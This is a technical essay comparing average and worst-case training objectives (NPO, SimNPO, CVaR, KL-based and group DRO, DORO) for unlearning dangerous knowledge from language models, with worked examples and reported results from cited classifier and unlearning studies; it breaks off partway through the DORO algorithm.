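# Worst-case versus average objectives for removing dangerous capabilities from AI models

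## Forgetting on average and forgetting in the worst case

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The field began with privacy, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, and a model trained on that data may keep repeating it. A newer motive is safety. A language model that knows enough about biology or computer security could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so its developer may want to remove that knowledge before release. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) discuss cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety in particular, and warn that information in these areas can do good as well as harm.

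The cleanest way to remove knowledge is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the unwanted examples. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes this retrained model as the ideal, so an edited model should behave as if it had never seen those examples. Retraining a large language model for every removal costs too much, so practical methods train the existing model a little further on an objective designed to remove the unwanted knowledge. That knowledge comes as many separate examples, but training minimizes a single number, which in most methods is an average over the examples. The average can be low while a handful of examples remain almost untouched, which raises the question of whether training should target the worst-forgotten examples instead.

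### The objective

Two sets of examples define the task. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. For a language model, an example is typically a question with an answer, and the model, with its adjustable parameters θ, assigns the answer some probability p. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write unlearning as one minimization problem:

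minimize over θ: (mean forget loss on the forget set) + λ × (mean retain loss on the retain set)

The forget loss is a per-example score, and a high value always means that the model still remembers the example. The retain loss is usually −log p for the answers in the retain set, the same quantity that ordinary training minimizes, so it rises when the model gets worse at things it should keep. The weight λ sets how much forgetting a developer will give up for a given amount of protection for those abilities.

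Raising the retain weight λ can improve both forgetting and general ability, up to a point. Zhang, Lin and their co-authors tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with twenty questions about each of 200 invented authors. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with the retrained one. A value near 1 means that the test finds no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed a tenth of the authors and raised the retain weight from 0 to 5, the model's general performance improved throughout, while forget quality improved up to a weight of about 2 and then got worse. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the model's sentence patterns while the forget loss removes the facts, so that the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a retrained model would.

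### Three forget losses

The oldest choice of forget loss for language models is the log-probability of the answer:

gradient ascent: forget loss = log p

The method is called gradient ascent because minimizing log p is the same as increasing the ordinary training loss. This unlearning loss, log p, is close to 0 when the model is sure of the answer and has no lower bound, since it goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU runs with gradient ascent alone, forget quality improved briefly and then fell, general performance dropped quickly to zero, and the model ended up producing gibberish. An example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters about as much as before, so the model keeps moving away from where it started.

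The lack of a lower bound on log-probability affects averages as well as stability. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of one easy answer by 100 and leaves nine others unchanged. The mean over the ten falls by 10, the same as if every answer had fallen by 10. Gradient ascent can therefore improve the average without limit while the model retains most of the forget set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half. With p₀ for the probability that the original model gave the answer, and a sharpness constant γ, the loss is

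NPO: forget loss = (2/γ) log(1 + (p/p₀)^γ)

At the start p equals p₀, and every example has the same loss, (2/γ) log 2. As p falls far below p₀, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^γ/(p^γ + p₀^γ), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as p falls. With γ = 1, an answer at a hundredth of its original probability gets a factor of about 0.02. As γ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any fixed p, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier with nearly unrelated inputs, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Language models are far more complex, but the paper's TOFU curves show the same contrast.

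SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer instead. For an answer of L tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes),

SimNPO: forget loss = (2/γ) log(1 + p^(γ/L))

Here p^(1/L) is the typical probability per token, so the loss depends on how readily the model would produce the answer now, regardless of its earlier behaviour. This loss also cannot fall below zero. Their full formula also contains a margin constant, which they set to zero by default because a larger margin can make the model lose general ability faster. The method remains in use. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a version with the margin and without an explicit retain term.

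NPO and SimNPO differ in which examples they treat as worst-forgotten, so any objective that targets those examples depends on which loss it uses. If the probability of one answer drops from 0.9 to 0.09 and that of another, equally long answer drops from 0.001 to 0.0001, their NPO losses are identical because both probabilities have fallen to a tenth of their starting value. But the model still gives the first answer about 9% of the time and the second only about 0.01% of the time, and SimNPO gives the first a higher loss. "Worst-forgotten" therefore means the smallest relative drop under NPO and the highest remaining per-token probability under SimNPO. Neither exactly measures residual knowledge, which is what the model still knows of an example after unlearning, because a model may know a fact and phrase it differently.

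There is some evidence that NPO removes some examples more thoroughly than others. Fan and colleagues split the TOFU forget set by answer length and measured a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. Both numbers are p-values far above 0.05, so the gap alone is weak evidence. On examples that the original model had memorized strongly, however, forget quality under NPO was close to zero. They attribute this to p₀ in the formula. A strongly memorized answer has a high p₀, which shrinks the factor in the gradient on examples where a stronger update is needed. Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual examples in *BalDRO*, a worst-case approach to language model unlearning. Examples that began in similar states soon diverged under NPO, with some forgotten early and others hardly changing. By the time the slow examples are forgotten, the fast ones may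 be over-forgotten, which damages the model's other knowledge.

### From many losses to one number

The n examples in the forget set have forget losses f₁, …, fₙ. The retain term stays as it is. The remaining choice is how to combine the forget losses into one number. People who manage financial risk or design structures to withstand storms have long faced the same choice.

The mean, (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n, counts a unit of loss equally wherever it occurs. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, considers averages suitable for long-run operation, where ups and downs can safely cancel. The maximum depends only on the example with the highest loss, however unusual that example is, and Rockafellar calls this approach very conservative. It is also awkward to train with, because only the example with the highest loss at any moment contributes a gradient.

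Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and worst-case objectives. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of examples, called the tail of the distribution. With α = 0.1 and a thousand examples, it averages the hundred highest losses. At α = 1 it is the mean over all examples, and as α shrinks it approaches the maximum loss. If there are n examples and αn is not a whole number, the last example to enter the tail counts only in part. With ten examples and α = 0.15, for instance, CVaR is the worst loss plus half of the second worst, divided by 1.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out this splitting for finite data in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

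Computing CVaR by its definition requires finding the threshold that separates the tail from the rest, and the threshold moves whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this. They worked with portfolios of stocks and bonds, but their formula holds for any losses:

CVaR = minimum over t of { t + (1/(αn)) × [max(f₁ − t, 0) + … + max(fₙ − t, 0)] }

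The number t is a trial threshold, and each example contributes only the amount by which it exceeds t. Raising t by a small step adds that step to the objective and subtracts 1/(αn) of it for every example above t. The objective therefore falls as long as more than αn examples lie above t, so its minimum is where the tail begins, and the minimum value is the tail's mean. This means one can train the model and adjust t in a single minimization. For a suitable loss function and a convex set of portfolios, Rockafellar and Uryasev could also guarantee that the combined problem has no local minima that aren't global. That guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but the formula remains exact.

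CVaR summarizes the worst losses better than a single threshold would, because it depends on how high they are. Value at risk, the finance term for the value below which 90% of the losses fall, is the same whether the remaining 10% are slightly higher or enormous.

### Choosing the weights by their worst effect

All these summaries can also be derived by weighting the examples. If example i has weight qᵢ, where the weights are nonnegative and add to 1, the weighted loss is q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ. Equal weights give the mean. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fixes a set of permitted weightings, finds the one with the highest weighted loss, and trains the model to reduce that loss. If every weighting is permitted, all the weight goes to the worst example and the result is the maximum. If no example may receive more than 1/α times its equal share, the result is CVaR, because the weighted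 loss is highest when the examples with the highest losses get as much weight as the limit allows. A developer who chooses a DRO objective is therefore choosing which reweightings of the data to guard against.

One popular permitted set is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball of radius ρ, which contains every weighting whose KL divergence from equal weights is at most ρ. For weights qᵢ on n examples, this divergence is the sum of qᵢ log(n qᵢ). It is zero when the weights are equal and reaches log n when one example has all the weight.

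The least favorable weights in the ball have a simple form. As Shao and colleagues do for unlearning, replace the hard limit ρ by a price β per unit of divergence, and look for the weights that maximize

sum of qᵢfᵢ − β × sum of qᵢ log(n qᵢ)

while adding to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, with a constant μ to enforce the total of 1, gives

fᵢ − β log(n qᵢ) − β − μ = 0

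Since β and μ are the same for every example, log(n qᵢ) must equal fᵢ/β plus a constant, and therefore

qᵢ = exp(fᵢ/β) / [exp(f₁/β) + … + exp(fₙ/β)]

Each weight is proportional to the exponential of that example's loss divided by β. The expression is concave in the weights, so this point is its maximum. To find the maximum's value, write M for the mean of exp(fⱼ/β) over all examples. Then log(n qᵢ) = fᵢ/β − log M. Substituting this into the expression cancels every fᵢ and leaves

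β log M, that is, β × log(mean of exp(loss/β))

KL-based DRO minimizes this number. Risk theorists have studied the same formula as the entropic risk measure, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives its link to the KL divergence as a general result.

The constant β is a temperature. When it is large, the weights are almost equal and the objective is close to the mean loss plus, to a first approximation, the variance of the losses divided by 2β. As β shrinks, more of the weight goes to the highest loss, and the objective approaches the maximum. Training is ordinary gradient descent with each example's gradient multiplied by its current weight qᵢ. When the method is combined with NPO, each gradient is multiplied by two factors that both shrink as the model forgets that example. NPO's own factor depends only on the example itself, while qᵢ depends on how the example's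 loss compares with the others.

Shao and colleagues hold β constant for stability and simplicity, so the effective radius ρ changes during training. It is near zero while the losses are about equal and grows once some examples lag behind. Keeping the radius fixed would also require minimizing βρ + β log M over β at every step.

Group DRO restricts the permitted weightings differently. The developer divides the data into groups, say by topic, and permits only mixtures of the groups, so examples in the same group have equal weight. The weighted loss is then a weighted average of the groups' mean losses, and no average can exceed its largest member. The worst case therefore puts all the weight on the group with the highest mean loss, and that mean loss is the objective. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prefer groups to divergence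 balls because a ball can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. However, somebody must know the right groups in advance. When nobody does, CVaR offers partial protection. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, show that if α is the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is never lower than the worst group's mean loss, because CVaR permits spreading all the weight evenly over any group of that size or larger.

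### Ten items and two models

A small example shows why the choice of objective matters. Suppose a forget set has ten items and, for simplicity, the forget loss of each item is its residual knowledge, from 0 (completely gone) to 1 (fully intact). Model A has a loss of 0.20 on every item. Model B has a loss of 0.05 on nine items and 0.95 on the tenth.

| Summary of the ten losses | Model A | Model B | Better model |
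|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.14 | B |
| KL-based DRO, β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.186 | B |
| KL-based DRO, β = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 | A |
| Group DRO, two groups of five | 0.20 | 0.23 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | A |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.95 | A |

Model A scores 0.20 on every line because reweighting equal losses changes nothing. B's mean is (9 × 0.05 + 0.95)/10 = 0.14, so a developer who goes by the average picks B. With ten items and α = 0.1, the tail is a single item, so B's CVaR is 0.95 and a developer who goes by CVaR picks A. A has the lower CVaR for every α below 0.6, where the two models tie. B's value at risk at α = 0.1 is only 0.05, because nine of its ten losses are 0.05 and the measure ignores the size of the remaining one.

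For KL-based DRO, the answer depends on the temperature β. At β = 1, the hard item's exponential is exp(0.95), about 2.59, against 1.05 for each easy item. Its weight is 2.59/(9 × 1.05 + 2.59), or about 0.21, roughly double the equal share of 0.10. That is too little to change the ranking, so B stays ahead with an objective of 0.186 against 0.20 for A. At β = 0.25, the exponentials are exp(3.8), about 44.7, and exp(0.2), about 1.22. The hard item's weight rises to 0.80 and B's score to about 0.43, which puts A ahead. The crossover is near β = 0.81. The implied radius also grows, from a divergence of 0.06 at β = 1 to 1.37 at β = 0.25. The maximum possible with ten items is log 10, about 2.30.

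So knowing that a method uses a robust objective isn't enough. In this example, a method with β = 1 is formally DRO but still picks the model with an untouched item. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the losses. If the same residuals are recorded from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the scores at β = 1 become 0.40 for A and about 0.51 for B, which reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed. Rescaling cannot reverse a ranking by the mean, CVaR or the maximum, because these grow in proportion to the losses. Since gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO produce losses on very different scales, a temperature that works with one of them is a poor guide to what to use with another.

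### Why the tail might matter for hazards

Rockafellar asks of a safety requirement for a building, "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" A developer removing dangerous knowledge may feel the same. Someone who wants to misuse a model asks for the specific knowledge they need rather than drawing questions at random from the forget set. If they need the tenth item, they can get it almost intact from model B, despite its good average.

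The strength of this argument depends on how the items combine into harm. If each residual is an independent chance that the model answers correctly, a user who needs one random item succeeds with probability 0.20 against A and 0.14 against B, the same as their mean residuals. A user who knows which item survived in B can get it with probability 0.95. If any of the ten items would do and the user tries them all, the chances are 0.89 for A and 0.97 for B, so A's even forgetting helps only a little. If the harmful project needs all ten items and the user has no other source for any of them, the chance is about one in ten million for A and two in a trillion for B. B is then by far the safer model, because it has almost entirely forgotten nine of the items the project needs. That advantage disappears if those nine items are in any textbook and the tenth is the one that people cannot find elsewhere.

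Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, ask a model separate questions, so their results do not show which of these situations applies. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may also combine pieces of information that look harmless on their own, so the relevant item might not be in the forget set. Trying harder to remove the items that most resist unlearning also has a drawback. Barez and colleagues expect that removing dual-use knowledge will strongly affect beneficial uses, and an item that resists unlearning may be one that legitimate users need.

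## Classifiers trained on their worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a few categories. At first, on two of their three tasks, minimizing the worst group's loss gave almost the same accuracy on that group as minimizing the average loss. This can happen with any model that can fit all its training examples at once, and a model that can forget its whole forget set is in a similar position.

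### Three tasks with a rare group

In each task, a shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples and the wrong one for a small group. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of the images by background alone. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

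In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model has to distinguish blond from dark hair. It can use gender as a shortcut because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples are blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" or "nobody", so a model can do well by looking for those words. Sagawa and colleagues divided the MultiNLI examples into six groups. In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples, the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

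The image classifier was ResNet50, a standard image network, and the sentence classifier was BERT, an early language model. Both had already been trained on other data and have far more parameters than these tasks have examples.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group and updates it along with the model. At each step it takes an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(ν × loss), where ν is a small step size, and rescales the weights so that they add to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the example and scales the step by the group's weight. Because the multiplications accumulate, the weights reflect each group's losses since the start of training, whereas the weights in KL-based DRO depend only on the current losses. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. Their algorithm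 changes the weights gradually, and it added less than 5% to the running time.

### Training to convergence and stopping early

They first trained both kinds of model until the loss stopped improving, which took up to 300 passes through the data. Both kinds then classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Average accuracy on new examples was nearly the same, at 97.3% for average training and 97.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was much lower and depended heavily on how they trained the models.

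| Worst-group test accuracy (%), average training / group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Stopped early | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly at convergence. That is fair for CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was 17 points better on Waterbirds. Perhaps the weights still had some effect because training time was finite, though the paper does not discuss the gap.

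The results changed when the researchers prevented the models from fitting the training data perfectly. They either stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences, or penalized the sum of the squared parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times as strongly as usual. The stronger penalty helped on the two image tasks but not on MultiNLI. A model that cannot fit every training example must get some wrong, and with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, average training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, against 97.5% for group DRO. Early stopping with group DRO lowered average accuracy by one to three points.

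The early-stopping row exaggerates group DRO's advantage because stopping average training early hurts the rare groups. A developer who cared about those groups and had only average training would train for longer. With the best settings for each method, the advantage is still large, at 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Fixed weights that count every group equally achieve much of the gain on images without DRO, reaching 88.0% and 83.3% on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, however, they reached only 64.8%, slightly worse than average training, apparently because they overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

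Even with a strong penalty, the group with the highest training loss may not be the worst one on new data. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made training prioritize small groups by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. That raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

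### Why a vanishing loss removes the difference

The losses in these tasks cannot be negative, so if their average is zero, every loss must be zero. Any model that reaches zero average loss is therefore optimal for the average, for the worst group and for every other reweighting of the same examples.

Much the same holds when the losses are merely small. The mean loss of a group with a share s of the data is at most the overall mean divided by s. The smallest group in Waterbirds is about one eighty-sixth of the training set, so if the overall mean loss is 0.0001, no group's mean can exceed 0.0086. Likewise, CVaR cannot exceed the mean divided by α. The argument applies only if the losses have the same lower bound on every example and the model is flexible enough to approach it on all examples at once.

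CVaR can also be redundant when errors remain, if each example counts only as right or wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) has a short proof. Suppose a classifier gets 3% of the examples wrong and α is 10%. The tail then contains all the errors, which make up 30% of it, so CVaR is the error rate divided by α. If the error rate is above α, CVaR is 1. A model with more errors therefore never has a lower CVaR than one with fewer. A developer who scores each forget example as remembered or forgotten would gain nothing by switching from the mean to CVaR, unless the model answers at random with some probability.

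But training on two objectives that share their minimizers may still produce different models. A model with more parameters than examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and these may give different answers on new inputs. The weights might still steer training toward a better solution.

### One endpoint for every weighting

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, in some important cases, generalized reweighting cannot improve on empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual name for training on the average loss. They define generalized reweighting as any method that gives each training example a weight at each step and then reduces the weighted loss. The weights may stay fixed or change during training, so the definition covers group DRO, CVaR and KL-based DRO.

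The simplest case is a linear model, whose output for an input x is the inner product θ·x, with more parameters than training examples. With the squared loss ½(θ·x − y)² for a target y, and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent is

θ → θ − η × sum of qᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Each term in the sum is a multiple of one of the inputs. The weights qᵢ affect the multiples, but every step is a linear combination of the same n inputs, and so is the total change in θ after any number of steps. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all n targets, because there are n unknown coefficients and n independent equations. Any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore produce the same total change in θ.

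Suppose a linear model with parameters θ is trained by gradient descent from θ = (0, 0, 0) on the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and 0. Each step adds multiples of the two inputs to θ, so every reachable θ has the form (a, b, a + b). The targets require 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Training therefore ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), whether the examples are weighted equally or one gets nine times as much weight as the other. The parameters (1, 0, 0) would also fit both targets, but gradient descent from this starting point cannot reach them under any weighting. On a new input (0, 0, 1), every reweighted model outputs 1/3, while (1, 0, 0) would give 0.

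To guarantee that the training loss reaches zero, Zhai and colleagues assume a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive constants. CVaR may violate the second assumption because it gives zero weight to examples outside the tail. If all the losses reach zero anyway, the model still ends at the same point. But if a method permanently gives an example zero weight, it is effectively training on a smaller data set, whose solution may differ.

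They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Training on the average loss, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

### Wide networks and weak regularization

A neural network is not linear in its parameters. When its layers are very wide, however, training hardly moves each parameter, and the output stays close to a linear approximation around the starting point θ₀:

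output(x) ≈ starting output(x) + (θ − θ₀)·g(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at the start of training. This is a linear model with g(x) in place of x, so the subspace argument applies again. Zhai and colleagues had to prove that the approximation remains good throughout training, even while the weights change. They found that the outputs of a reweighted network and one trained on the average differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so halving this bound requires layers sixteen times as wide.

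The result still holds approximately under a weak penalty. If training also penalizes the squared distance from θ₀, the endpoint does depend on the weights. But Zhai and colleagues prove that for very wide networks, the outputs can differ from those of unpenalized average training only by an amount proportional to the square root of the remaining training loss. The weights therefore have little effect when the penalty lets the model fit nearly everything. In the digit experiment, the three methods reached the same endpoint with a penalty of strength 0.1. At strength 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the endpoints differed. Similarly, Sagawa and colleagues found that on CelebA, group DRO gained nothing under the usual penalty and a great deal under one a thousand times as strong.

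The theorem describes very wide, fully connected networks after unlimited training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for other networks. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) restates the theorem and adds that it holds for other gradient methods, including Adam, as long as the training loss reaches zero. The subspace argument doesn't establish this for Adam, because Adam rescales the step for each parameter separately. Its steps need not be combinations of the inputs, so in the example above it could leave the set of points (a, b, a + b). This gap matters for language models because developers commonly train them with Adam or a close variant.

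### Where the weights still count

Classifiers usually minimize a logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where the margin z is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. This loss never reaches zero, so once a linear classifier separates the training data, its parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* why fixed weights on the training examples then lose their influence, which Byrd and Lipton had observed in experiments. Whatever the weights, the direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Zhai and colleagues extended this result for linear models to weights that change during training.

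*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the shape of the loss. For a large margin z, the logistic loss is close to exp(−z). A weight of 10 makes this 10 × exp(−z), or about exp(−(z − 2.3)), which is the same as subtracting 2.3 from the margin and hardly matters once margins are in the hundreds. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin is. Wang and colleagues proved that with such a loss the final direction of a linear classifier depends on the weights. They then trained neural networks past the point of perfect training accuracy, on a small version of CelebA and on a set of cat and dog pictures with ten cats for every dog. The weights helped with the new loss and had little effect with the usual one.

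Another exception is training that ends early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With all examples weighted equally, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. When they weighted the rare digits more heavily, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both weightings lead to the same solution, and only the order of learning differs.

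Loss weights also matter when a model has too few parameters to fit all its training data, as can happen when developers retrain only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies that case and cites earlier experiments in which loss weights affected larger models less than smaller ones.

Group DRO does not always improve on ordinary training. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with nine groups of labels. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO was worse than ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on the finer ones. They attribute this to noisy group losses and unnecessary emphasis on groups that aren't hard. Their variant smooths the losses over time and only ever raises the weights of persistently hard groups, and it improved the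 labels on all four models. Zhai and colleagues also cite large comparisons on real applications in which robust methods did not significantly beat average training, even with early stopping. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore probably near the high end of what group DRO can achieve, since the shortcut in those datasets is strong and the researchers know exactly which groups it harms.

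### From fitting to forgetting

None of these experiments or theorems is about unlearning, so applying them to it is an inference. The closest match is NPO, whose loss cannot fall below zero. If z = log(p₀/p) is the drop in a forget answer's log-probability, the NPO loss is (2/γ) log(1 + exp(−γz)), a logistic loss with margin z. If a model is flexible enough to push every forget answer far below its original probability, all the losses approach zero, and the same model is best whether the objective is the mean, CVaR or the maximum.

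The weights of KL-based DRO, which start out equal under NPO, also even out again in that case. If the losses all end up between 0 and 0.01 and the temperature β is 0.25, the largest weight is at most 4% above the smallest. The weights differ more in between, while some examples are ahead of others. This reweighting can still affect the final model through the retain loss, through early stopping, or because the final parameters of a large network trained with Adam depend on the path training took.

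The retain loss matters only if it conflicts with forgetting. If it does, training ends where the weighted gradients of the forget examples balance the gradient of the retain loss, so changing the weights changes where training ends. If it doesn't, the forget losses and their gradients go to zero, and the weights stop having any effect. By analogy with the strong penalties on Waterbirds and CelebA, one would expect a worst-case objective to matter most when the retain weight λ is high enough to leave some examples partly remembered. The objective then influences which examples those are. Stopping early should have a similar effect. Practically every NPO run stops early by the standards of these theorems, which describe unlimited training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained for ten epochs on TOFU.

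Gradient ascent doesn't meet the conditions, because log p has no floor and even forgotten examples keep changing the parameters. In a linear classifier with the two inputs from the earlier example as the forget set, equal weights would move θ along the line through (0.5, 0.5, 1), and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would move it along the line through (0.9, 0.1, 1). The paths diverge, so the weights matter more the longer training runs, but the model is collapsing at the same time. Shao and colleagues note that gradient ascent has no stopping rule for individual examples, so it leaves some under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. Stopping the whole run early is difficult too. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply, and they found no pattern that would predict when to stop on other tasks.

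Experiments on language models confirm that the choice of weights can change the outcome of unlearning. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of weighting individual tokens in gradient ascent. The first favoured tokens that people had marked as important to the answer, and the second favoured tokens that the model still found likely. They then measured how much text remained extractable from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. On the forget set, where lower is better, the scores were 0.092 for the first method and 0.057 for the second. On the retain set, where higher is better, the scores were 0.408 and 0.386, so the second method forgot more but did slightly more damage. The researchers also found that nearly uniform weights do more harm to the retain set, while very uneven weights can leave the forgetting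 incomplete. The risk of incomplete forgetting is a reason to avoid setting the temperature β very low, although they did not test DRO.

Even perfect forgetting of the worst example is weak evidence that a model has forgotten facts outside the forget set. Group DRO fitted every training example in CelebA but classified only 41.1% of new examples in the worst group correctly. Similarly, a model can have a forget loss near zero on every listed question and still answer a question about a closely related fact. This is a serious concern when the forget texts differ from the questions people later ask. The theorem adds a further problem for methods that change only the weights on examples. If two of them end at the same parameters, they also give the same answers to every question outside the forget set. To change those answers, a developer would have to add examples, start from a different model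 or choose a different loss.

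## Training on the worst examples when the data contain errors

Unlike group DRO, CVaR does not need data sorted into groups. But the highest-loss examples include errors as well as rare cases, and CVaR weights both the same way. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of this on three real data sets and proposed discarding the examples with the very highest losses at each training step.

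### When the worst examples are errors

COMPAS, the smallest of the three datasets, has 5,049 training records for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. Race and sex define four overlapping groups. Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on the average loss, on CVaR and on χ²-DRO, which limits the squared distance of the example weights from equal weights. Both robust methods did worse than training on the average loss, even on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The losses they minimized fell steadily, so the optimizer was working properly.

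To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on the average loss and removed the 200 records with the highest loss. They did this five times, each time with a new model, removing 1,000 records and leaving 4,049. On the remaining records, both robust methods were stable and, as Zhai later wrote, outperformed training on the average loss. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This hardly affected average training, but the robust methods lost accuracy and began to fluctuate again.

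The second test shows that wrong labels alone can cause the problem, but the first is weaker evidence that they caused it in the original data. A model trained on the average loss predicts only about 69% of new COMPAS cases correctly, so many of the 1,000 removed records probably describe real people who did something unexpected. Removing them also makes the three objectives more alike, because fewer examples have high losses. For CVaR, however, it makes little difference whether a record is wrong or merely unpredictable, because in both cases training concentrates on something the model cannot learn.

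The other two data sets are much larger. CelebA again has hair colour as the target, but now with 16 overlapping groups. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic, with 269,038 training examples and 16 groups. The table gives results for each method at its best settings. The two DORO rows show results with the remedy.

| Average / worst-group test accuracy (%) | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
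|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by about as much. On CivilComments, it lowered average accuracy by three points without improving worst-group accuracy. CVaR also made training erratic. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next was 21.5 points for CVaR and 8.6 for average training, so stopping a CVaR run one epoch earlier or later could produce a very different model.

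### Discarding the worst before training on the rest

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimization. It adds a trimming fraction ε to the tail fraction α. For each batch of b examples, the CVaR version works as follows:

1. Compute the losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Discard the εb examples with the highest losses, rounding εb down to a whole number.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold t that minimizes the CVaR formula.
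4. Take one gradient step to reduce that CVaR, with t held fixed.

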